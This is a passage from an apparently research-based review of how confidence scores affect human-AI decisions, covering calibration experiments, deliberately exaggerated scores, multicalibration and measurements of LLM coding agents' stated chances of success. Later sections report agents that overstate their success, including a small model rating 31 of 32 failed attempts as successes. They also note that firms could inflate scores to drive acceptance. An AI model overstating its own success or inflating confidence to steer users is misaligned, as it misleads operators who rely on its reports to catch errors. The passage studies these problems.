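Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The second difference was 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23).

Showing the AI's confidence made no statistically significant difference. The average was −0.12 in the 101 results with a confidence display and −0.29 in the 269 without one, slightly favouring the display. Compared with people working alone, the gain from the AI was slightly smaller with a confidence display (0.59) than without one (0.66).

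Who was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 relative to the AI alone. This fits the complementary-knowledge explanation and suggests that operators may worsen the results of systems that outperform them.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on confidence displays. The evidence for this is weak because their review compares results with and without confidence displays across different experiments, which had different tasks, people and AI systems. The review was pre-registered, but this comparison was not. The review also measured overall performance, so it could not detect whether a display helped people reject more bad recommendations but also led them to reject more good ones.

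Ma and colleagues found this trade-off. In the first of their three experiments, 94 people made income predictions with an AI that was right on 15 of 20 cases, and 50 of them saw its calibrated confidence. Those who saw it over-relied on the AI less and under-relied on it more, and accuracy did not change significantly.

A confidence display can be worthwhile even if it causes as many mistakes as it prevents, as long as the ones it prevents do more harm. If accepting a bad drug dose does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, a doctor should welcome a display that prevents four bad doses from being accepted and causes four good ones to be rejected. This benefit can't appear with income predictions, because both kinds of mistake lose the same amount of money.

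### The operator's own confidence

An operator who disagrees with a recommendation has to compare the system's confidence with their own. If the system shows 60% confidence in its answer and the operator is 75% sure of the other answer, the operator should usually overrule it, provided both numbers are accurate. If operators who feel 75% sure are right only half the time, they will reject too many good recommendations.

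People's own confidence affects what they do with advice. According to *Why not both?* (2023), people benefited from a model's help mainly when they were unsure and the model was highly confident. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each additional point in a person's confidence rating lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but after seeing its answer they were right only 49.8% of the time. Many would probably have done better by following it. The test statistics imply that the experiment had only about 27 participants.

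Operators' own confidence can also distort their view of a system. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who had no information about a model's performance relied on it more if it agreed with them when they felt sure. An overconfident operator could therefore reject a good system because it contradicts their mistakes. Expertise does not guarantee accurate confidence. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Miller and co-authors that found no consistent correlation between clinicians' confidence and the accuracy of their decisions.

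Ma and colleagues tried to correct people's confidence directly. In their second experiment, 241 people made income predictions without AI. One group had to consider why their answer might be wrong before rating their confidence, another could bet on their answers, and a third began with a session that gave them feedback on whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. All three groups made more accurate predictions than a control group. The first and third also had better-calibrated confidence, though the first group found its exercise mentally demanding.

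The third experiment combined the feedback session with an AI that displayed its confidence. Among its 117 participants, those who had received feedback more often chose the more confident answer, whether their own or the AI's, and under-relied on the AI less. But their over-reliance did not fall significantly, and their accuracy did not improve significantly on cases where they and the AI initially disagreed. When the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, they made more errors than people who had not received feedback.

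Participants who received feedback on confidence gave more accurate final answers than the other group and than the AI alone. Much of this advantage was there before they saw the AI's recommendation, when they were right 78% of the time, compared with the AI's 75%. The feedback session had given them 20 extra cases with correct answers, so they may have just become better at predicting incomes. Telling whether the practice or the confidence feedback helped would have required a group that saw the same cases and answers without the confidence feedback.

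### When two sources of confidence do not fit together

Operators can find it hard to combine even a perfectly calibrated score with what they know. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) showed this in a card game with 703 people. In each round, the game picked a card from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the player guessed its colour after seeing 21 cards from the pile. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess.

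Suppose the AI shows a 55% chance of red for two equally common piles, one with 70% red cards and one with 40%. The score is calibrated because the two piles average 55% red. In one version of the game, the researchers showed players too few red cards from piles like the first and too many from piles like the second. Players would then feel surer of red with the second pile, where black is the better guess. The AI's score can't correct this mistake because it is the same for both piles.

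The researchers measure this conflict with the maximum alignment error:

MAE = max [P(red | a, h) − P(red | a′, h′)], where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Here a and a′ are two levels of the AI's confidence that the card is red, and h and h′ are two levels of the player's. The error is the largest drop in the true chance of red when neither the AI's nor the player's confidence drops. If the error is zero, red is never less likely when both are more confident, so the player can safely treat rising confidence as better evidence that the card is red.

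All three versions had the same calibrated AI. The error was 0.20 when the cards were misleading, 0.10 when the researchers exaggerated the difference between the piles, and 0.06 when the cards were a fair sample. Players whose first guess was not the better colour switched to it more often in the last two versions than in the misleading one, by at least 15 percentage points.

The researchers also adjusted the AI's scores to make them accurate for players at different levels of confidence, a technique called multicalibration. This lowered the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 but improved players' choices by only about two percentage points. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment can also help people learn more efficiently how best to use a score. Neither result shows how often serious misalignment occurs outside a game in which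 the researchers chose which cards to reveal.

Seeing an AI's confidence also changes people's own confidence, which creates another problem. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI that showed its confidence, and 40 more alone. People's confidence moved towards the AI's in the second stage and stayed closer to it in the third. Their confidence could therefore become less accurate even if their ability didn't change.

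If operators adopt the score as their own confidence, comparing the two adds no information. Designers can ask for the operator's judgement before showing the recommendation, as many of these experiments did, but the operator may already have absorbed the AI's level of confidence from earlier cases. Li and colleagues found that immediate feedback on whether each decision was right weakened this effect. An income-prediction experiment can give that feedback within seconds, but a doctor treating sepsis may wait days for an outcome.

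## Miscalibrated scores and scores adjusted for the reader

Most of the experiments on confidence scores described so far used roughly accurate scores. Operators often have to work with less accurate ones, partly because an agent tends to overestimate the value of the action it recommends. Even an accurate score may not be the best one to display if people misread it, so some researchers deliberately change calibrated scores.

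### Whether people notice a wrong score

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its confidence score averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third. After ten practice photos, they classified 30 more without learning which answers were right.

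Only about a quarter of the people shown miscalibrated scores noticed the problem. The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 126 people and gave them more help during practice. They told these participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them the right answers and the AI's overall accuracy.

| | Score too low (60%) | Score right on average (70%) | Score too high (80%) |
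|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the miscalibration, without help | 29% | – | 26% |
| Noticed the miscalibration, with help | 76% | – | 74% |
| AI's advice adopted, without help | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| AI's advice adopted, with help | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice, without help | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice, with help | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |

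Without help, the high score led people to accept more wrong advice, and a measure of this rose from 28% to 41%. The low score made people reject more right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice, since the same measure stayed at 30%. Deliberately pessimistic estimates might therefore make an agent's operators more reluctant without making them better at catching mistakes.

With this help, people using the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, and their accuracy hardly changed. They also trusted the AI's answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. The wording of the message about overconfidence may have contributed. Its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Telling people how often the AI was right at each score would have been more useful, but a developer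 who knows that can correct the score itself.

### Learning to correct a score

People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated score if they quickly find out whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence score. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the score was the only clue to whether the researchers would count the AI as right. In each of 50 trials, participants judged whether the AI was right and then saw the result.

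| AI's scores | Correct judgements, first 10 | Correct judgements, last 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when the AI was right) | 42% | 69% |

The researchers describe the learning with a formula that converts the displayed confidence c into the person's own estimate v of the chance that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

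Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is their sensitivity to the score. Both change a little after every result. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so people treated a score of 50% like 65% and a score of 20% like 41%. People who saw scores that were too high or too low mostly learned to compensate. To compensate for reversed scores, w has to become negative, but 44% of participants never managed this and ended up with a w of about zero, which means they ignored the score.

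A real agent's scores would be harder to learn from than the ones in this experiment. The experiment's scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have been correct 97% of the time, and their error stayed the same throughout. A real agent overestimates the value of its recommended action most when the recommendation is wrong, so a dispatcher who learned to subtract the average error would still overestimate the bad recommendations.

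### Trust after confident mistakes

A few confident mistakes can also make people distrust later scores that are reliable. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet up to ten cents on whether an AI had answered a question correctly. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers. One group saw 60 questions with reliable scores. Another saw ten questions with reliable scores, then five wrong answers with scores of 70–100%, then 45 more questions with reliable scores.

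After the five mistakes, the second group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the first group. A third group saw five right answers with very low scores instead, and its bets fell much less. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident mistakes:

| Confident mistakes | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Winnings per question after the mistakes |
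|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

People who had seen five mistakes eventually judged the AI's answers almost as well as people who had seen none, but they kept betting less. A single mistake had no statistically significant effect on bets.

Some of this caution was reasonable. Under the rules that generated the scores, a player would on average have seen two or three right answers scored 70–85% before the mistakes, and then two or three wrong ones in the same range. By the end of the game, the player would have seen about 14 right answers in that range, so continued caution lost money. The reliable scores were also easier to use than ordinary calibrated ones, because every answer scored above 55% was right and every answer scored below 45% was wrong.

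Distrust spread from one type of question to the other. When confident mistakes appeared only in the mathematics questions or only in the trivia questions, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that type and by 0.5 cents on the other. An operator might similarly start to doubt a robot's good forecasts for dry ground after several bad ones for mud.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports a similar drop in trust after an AI misled someone, followed by worse performance on the next task. Over the whole experiment, though, seeing outcomes generally increased both trust and performance.

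### Exaggerating the score on purpose

If people give good advice too little weight, a higher score might correct this. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, first recorded how 246 people changed their answers after seeing advice. The four tasks were dating paintings, recognizing cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The researchers trained a model to predict these changes, then used it to find the adjustment to the scores that should make people's final answers most accurate. For the answer that the advice favours, the adjustment is

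displayed score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(αA + β)))

where A is the logarithm of the original odds, log(c / (1 − c)). With α = 1 and β = 0 the score doesn't change. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 50% becomes 73%, 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%.

The team tested the fitted adjustment on new participants, 50 per task, who saw either the original or the exaggerated scores. Accuracy was higher with the exaggerated scores on nearly all the tasks in the United States. In Britain, where the team tested only two tasks, it rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when they combined the data from the two countries (p = 0.009).

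These tasks suited exaggeration because the advice was right 78–90% of the time, while people in the first stage were right only 64–73% of the time on their own. The researchers had also described the advice as about 80% accurate, which was too low for paintings (90%) and cities (87%), so exaggeration may have helped partly by offsetting that description. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants.

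Accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer bad recommendations. In the hypothetical case below, exaggeration leads an operator to accept 70% of bad recommendations instead of 50%, and to reject 10% of good ones instead of 20%.

| Per 100 recommendations | Original score | Exaggerated score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad: wrong decisions | 23 | 16 |
| 10 bad: harm, if accepting a bad one counts ten times as much | 68 | 79 |
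| 40 bad: wrong decisions | 32 | 34 |

With ten bad recommendations, the operator makes fewer mistakes overall but catches three of the bad ones instead of five.

### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

Nizri and colleagues base their adjustment on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. According to the theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The weight of a probability p is

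w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers used γ = 0.71, an estimate for Americans from an international survey. At p = 0.9, the weight is 0.928 / 1.177, or about 0.79, so people would treat a 90% chance of rain like a 79% chance. To make them treat it like 90%, the display has to show about 97%, because 97% has a weight of about 0.90.

The function has no simple inverse, so the researchers used an approximation. It is close for low and middling probabilities but overshoots for high ones:

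| Calibrated probability | Weight if displayed unchanged | Exact correction | The researchers' approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% | 56% |
| 80% | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| 90% | 79% | 97% | 99.8% |

Above about 91%, the approximation gives more than 100%. A recommendation that fails one time in ten would look almost certain to succeed, which is dangerous on a display meant to help people find failures.

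The researchers also tested the adjustment on loan decisions, with 35 people for each of five versions of the score. As with the rain forecasts, adjusting the calibrated scores brought people's decisions closer to the predictions. This closer match doesn't show that the decisions were better, because someone who follows every prediction also follows the wrong ones. In prospect theory, w(p) describes how much a probability counts in a choice, not what a person believes. So someone might understand that 90% means nine times in ten and still be cautious because of the remaining 10%.

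### Matching the score to the operator's own confidence

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that the score should account for the operator's own confidence. They assume that a sensible person who accepts a recommendation would also accept it if the score, their own confidence, or both were higher. They prove that some perfectly calibrated scores prevent anyone who behaves this way from making the best decisions.

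The table shows a case of this kind. Each entry is the true chance that a parcel robot succeeds, and all four situations are equally common.

| | Score 40% | Score 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher doubtful | 20% | 70% |
| Dispatcher confident | 60% | 50% |

Both scores are calibrated, since the columns average 40% and 60%. If a run is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 55%, a confident dispatcher should send the robot at a score of 40% and hold it back at 60%, but hardly anyone would discover that rule.

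The condition that rules out such cases is

P(success | b, h) ≤ P(success | b′, h′) whenever b ≤ b′ and h ≤ h′

where b and b′ are two scores and h and h′ are two levels of the operator's confidence. In other words, the alignment error from the card game must be zero. If this holds, some sensible rule is also the best one. Calibrating the score separately for each level of the operator's confidence (multicalibration) is enough to guarantee it. In the example, a doubtful dispatcher would see 20% or 70% and a confident one would see 60% or 50%, and both could send the robot whenever the display was above 55%.

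The condition also leaves the operator less to learn. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* shows that, when the condition holds, the best rule is a single score cut-off for each level of the operator's confidence. With four confidence levels and 20 possible scores, an operator needs to learn four cut-offs instead of what to do in 80 separate situations.

The evidence that adjusting scores for the reader helps people is still limited. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first reanalysed data from four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues had collected. City recognition came closest to meeting the alignment condition, and it was the only task in which people with advice outperformed the advice alone. But the tasks also differed in many other ways, so the researchers later ran the card game, where they could vary the alignment directly. Multicalibration improved results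 slightly in that experiment, most clearly when players had a good first guess to keep. There was only weak evidence that it helped them correct a bad one.

Multicalibration also takes a lot of data. The researchers recruited 302 people just to set up the adjustment, and they could use the true proportion of red cards in each pile, whereas a hospital would have only the outcomes of past cases. With four levels of confidence and five groups of scores for each, as in the game, the hospital would need about 2,000 past cases to estimate the rate for each combination to within about five percentage points (one standard error). Doctors would also have to state their confidence before seeing the score.

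### The case against adjusted scores

An exaggerated score is not a truthful report. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their adjusted scores can mislead people, and say the method isn't ready for practical use. They compare the method to a nudge that helps people absorb what a number like 70% means. Nizri and colleagues similarly argue that decisions depend on the probability people perceive, not the one displayed. But this defence works only for people who misread scores in the expected way. Someone who takes the adjusted 97% literally will expect three failures in a hundred instead of the actual ten.

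Users may also adapt to an exaggerated score. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study this, and they gave no feedback during their experiment. The experiment by Li and Steyvers suggests that operators who get feedback would learn to discount the score, which would remove its benefit. If the score shows 80% when the true chance of being right is 60%, four in ten of those recommendations will be wrong, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found that five confident mistakes were enough to lower trust for the rest of the session. Without feedback, the exaggeration may keep helping, but operators won't notice if it starts to do harm.

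Designers can refit the adjustment when the stakes or the share of bad recommendations change. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest choosing it with a measure of loss that reflects how much harm each mistake does. In the hypothetical table above, if accepting a bad recommendation did ten times as much harm, that would mean exaggerating the score less, or even understating it. However, designers have to know about the change first. If a storm raises the share of bad routes from 10% to 40%, the old exaggeration will cause mistakes before anyone has new data.

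Li, Yang and colleagues also warn that adjusted scores could serve interests other than the user's. A company that earns money whenever customers accept its recommendations has a reason to exaggerate the scores, and could claim that the adjustment helps customers interpret them.

Multicalibration largely avoids the charge of dishonesty because its scores still match how often recommendations succeed, but it has other problems. Two dispatchers could see different numbers for the same run, and one who doesn't know that the score already reflects their confidence might count that confidence twice. People may also reject a system's assessment of them. Ma and colleagues report that some users in their earlier work doubted the system's estimate of how likely they were to be right, which made it less effective. This was one reason they later tried to improve people's own confidence instead.

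### Percentages, frequencies, words and ranges

Designers can also leave the probability unchanged and present it differently. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) compared four displays for people without medical training judging whether photos of skin showed cancer. The displays showed either no score, the model's original percentage, a calibrated percentage, or the calibrated score as a frequency, such as nine out of ten similar cases.

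The calibrated percentage had no significant advantage over the original one. The frequency seemed to help people adjust their reliance, and it reduced their tendency to favour evidence for their first answer. This is some support for frequencies, which the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues also used. But the photo experiment had only 15 images, and the AI was wrong on three, so it is a weak test of whether people catch bad recommendations.

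Words are easier to read than numbers but hide differences. For example, the parcel robot's label "good" covers a wide range of crash risks. The robot experiments by Conlon and colleagues compared such labels with no report, but not with percentages. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends categories or suggested actions in many situations, and numbers where people expect them. It also advises designers to generally avoid showing low-confidence results. That would leave an operator unaware of the recommendations that most need checking, though it may suit a shopping app.

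*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and co-authors, with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The content of an explanation may matter more than its length. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from a quiz question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched.

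Displays often use colour, but the experiments described here don't isolate its effect. Li, Yang and colleagues showed every participant a coloured bar next to the percentage, and the colours in the sepsis study did not represent the AI's estimates.

A range can convey more than a single percentage. A robot that succeeded in 9 of 10 similar runs and one that succeeded in 900 of 1,000 would both show 90%. With a 95% confidence interval, the first would show roughly 60–98% and the second 88–92%. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites work by Bhatt and co-authors as evidence that people make better decisions with an estimate and an interval than with the estimate alone.

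A display can also list several possible answers. If the list is built to contain the right answer nine times in ten, a long list means the system is unsure. But the two-answer lists in Xu and colleagues' experiment mainly helped people accept correct suggestions, not catch wrong ones. A list of acceptable drug doses, like the one Liu and colleagues designed for sepsis, could still help a doctor who has a reason to prefer one of them, but not if the right dose is missing.

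## Language-model agents that state their chance of success

An operator can ask a language model for its chance of success as a percentage, whereas a parcel robot can display a value estimate only if its designers built it to calculate one. This matters most for agents such as coding assistants, which read files, run commands and rewrite software over many steps before a person decides whether to accept the result. In tests, the percentages these agents stated were usually far too high and were only weakly related to whether the agents succeeded.

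### Where the number can come from

Some language models are trained with a critic, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as an additional copy of the model that predicts a value at every token (a word or part of a word). If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this value is roughly the chance that the finished answer will be right. It isn't exact because developers usually also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its original behaviour. They need the critic only for training, and users don't normally see its output.

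Many developers now train models without a critic. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), critics take up a lot of memory, need many examples before they become useful, and are often wrong about half-finished text. The guide describes an alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and the group's average reward replaces the critic's prediction. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.375. This works in training because a program grades every attempt, but an operator with a new task usually has no such grader.

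A program can also compute a score from the probability that a language model assigns to each token it writes. If an agent writes a command of 20 tokens and gives each a probability of 0.95, the whole command has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, while the average per token is 95%. Neither figure measures the chance that the task will succeed, because a model can assign a high probability to every token of a command that deletes the wrong file.

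Developers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts success from the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text). A probe requires access to those activations and, for training, past runs with known outcomes. A probability that the model states in words requires neither, so it is the easiest of these estimates to show an operator.

### How accurate training critics are

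In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared a critic's value estimates with actual outcomes. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B, a small mathematics model, on competition problems. To measure the true value of a reasoning step, they had the model finish the solution 256 times from that point and counted how often it was right. The standard error of the resulting success rate is at most about three percentage points.

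Even late in training, the critic's estimates were within five points of the true value only about 65% of the time. It often gave high values to steps from which the model almost never reached the right answer, and low values to promising ones. When the researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one about as often as random guessing would (20% of the time) for most of training.

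This critic explained 70–90% of the variation in returns, so it looked well trained by that standard measure. It may have scored this high because most of the variation is between problems rather than between steps within a problem. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem in half of a set and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest, and each possible next step raises or lowers that chance by five percentage points. A critic that outputs only 90% or 10%, depending on the problem, explains 98% of the variation in the true chances, even though it gives every next step in a problem the same value.

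The critic's errors also grew later in a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest this is because early steps look more like the training data than later ones do. An operator who watched such a number during a long task would find it least reliable towards the end.

When the researchers replaced the critic with the average result of nine fresh completions from each step, the trained models solved more problems. An operator could estimate the chance of success the same way in mathematics, if a program can check the answers, but not in tasks where every completion would send an email or change a customer's booking. DeepSeekMath 7B is long out of date, so the experiment shows how a critic can fail but doesn't measure how accurate current critics are.

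### Asking before, during and after a coding task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' stated chances of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run the code.

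The researchers asked the second agent for estimates before, during and after the coding agent's work. Before the work, the second agent saw only the task and the existing software. During the work, it saw the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the coding agent's steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed changes to the software). In another version of this review, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

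| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

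After an ordinary review, 72% of estimates for failed patches were 70% or higher. An operator who accepted every patch with an estimate that high would have accepted most of the failed ones.

The AUROCs after an ordinary review are close to 0.5, which is what random guessing would give. For all three models, estimates made before the work did slightly better than those made after an ordinary review, even though the agent had less information. But the 95% intervals are wide. For GPT-5.2-Codex they run from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards, so the difference could be due to chance.

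If the difference is real, a plausible-looking patch may distract the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a setting in the underlying software. After reviewing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Estimates usually fell during the work, most sharply for Claude Opus 4.5, whose average was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters. The decline gave little warning of failure, because the estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs (46 points, compared with 38). Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

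Asking three models instead of one didn't solve the problem. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The researchers also couldn't explain the overconfidence by a model's preference for its own work. In a smaller test, GPT-5.2-Codex scored its own patches higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also preferred GPT's patches to its own.

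Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates and reduced calibration error for every model. The share of failed patches that scored at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%. The review cost $0.52 per patch, up from $0.23.

In one case, a patch was supposed to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%. The patch failed, and an operator who read the bug-hunting reviewer's explanation would have known where to look.

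### Why rescaling fixed the average but found no more errors

When estimates are too high, a search for bugs can improve calibration by lowering them all by about the same amount. It can also improve calibration by lowering the estimates for bad patches more than those for good patches, and only this makes failures easier to find.

| Average fall in the estimate after a search for bugs | Successful patches | Failed patches |
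|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, nearly all the benefit came from a general reduction in its estimates. For the other two models, the search seems to have added information about which patches were bad, although neither difference was statistically significant.

Kaddour and colleagues then used Platt scaling to rescale the scores from GPT's ordinary reviews. This method multiplies the logarithm of the stated odds by α and adds β, with both numbers fitted to past outcomes. It has the same form as the adjustment that researchers used to exaggerate scores for human readers. The rescaling reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs.

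With the illustrative values α = 0.2 and β = −0.85, a stated 90% becomes 40%, 73% becomes 34% and 50% becomes 30%. The new numbers fit a model that solves about a third of its tasks. But whenever α is positive, the formula keeps the scores in the same order, so a failed patch that scored higher than a successful one still does, and the AUROC stays at 0.58.

Rescaling can still change what the operator does. If catching a bad patch is worth ten times the effort of a check, a patch with a raw score of 92% doesn't seem worth checking, but the same patch rescaled to 40% clearly does. This would help an operator who has time to check every patch, but one who can check only ten in a hundred would choose almost the same ten with either set of scores.

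### Learning from failure

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks. All the models overestimated their chances of success, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they could solve. Larger and newer models were not generally better at this, and only the Claude models showed a trend towards improvement.

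In a second experiment, each model received nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each. It gained a dollar for a successful task and lost a dollar for a failed one, and learned the result before the next offer. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost every contract and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to make money by learning to accept only about half, although its estimates separated good contracts from bad ones no better than before. For example, a model that accepts 60% of the tasks it can solve and 40% of those it can't will earn 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 10 cents per contract. An operator could similarly profit from an overconfident score by requiring a higher score before accepting a task, as long as the score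 ranks tasks better than chance.

The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated probabilities, so an agent that decides for itself when to ask for help will probably ask too rarely if it overestimates its chance of success.

The researchers also tested ten models on 499 longer software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, asking for a new estimate after every action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their estimates first became better at separating successes from failures, because confidence rose quickly in the runs that would succeed. Later, confidence gradually rose in the failing runs as well, and the AUROC fell below its starting point. Most of the OpenAI models improved modestly. Models that reasoned at length before answering were no better than the others.

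These results differ from the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues saw. In the earlier study, the working agent rated its own progress, while Kaddour's team had a second agent judge it. The tasks and models also differed. A developer who wants to show an estimate while an agent works would have to test when it is informative for that agent.

### Measurements from late 2026

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested three models on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, a strong model with publicly available weights, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points. The other two models, both much smaller, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder benchmark, all three stated lower probabilities, but their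 success rates fell further, so the gaps grew by two or three points.

GLM-5.2 also had the best Brier score on the easier benchmark, 0.21. But it solved 73% of those tasks, and stating 73% every time would have scored slightly better, at 0.20. On one task, both GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B was also poor at judging its finished work. On another task, it rated 31 of its 32 attempts as successes, when only one had succeeded.

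*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) gave a more powerful model a much harder test. In August 2026, the researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. After they removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model resolved nine of them, with computer-checked proofs. That is remarkable for open research problems, but the model's estimates implied that it would resolve about 54.

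| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model's estimates were more useful for ranking the problems than as literal percentages. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, or 24%, compared with 7% of the rest. The AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. Some of the nine were also related problems solved by the same argument.

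The way the model chose its problems may also explain part of the overconfidence. Choosing problems for their high estimated chance of success favors those whose chances are overestimated, just as choosing the top-rated drug dose favors doses that are overrated. The model might have been less overconfident about problems someone else chose.

Newer models have superseded all those in these experiments, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They solve more tasks, which can remove overconfidence without making their estimates more informative. Those estimates could then resemble the display that always shows 80%, which is calibrated but doesn't help operators find errors.

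### Reading the number from activations or repeated runs

If a model states poor estimates, its internal activations may still contain better information. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested this in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* with three small coding models on three kinds of task. Their probe reads the activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run and predicts whether the run succeeded.

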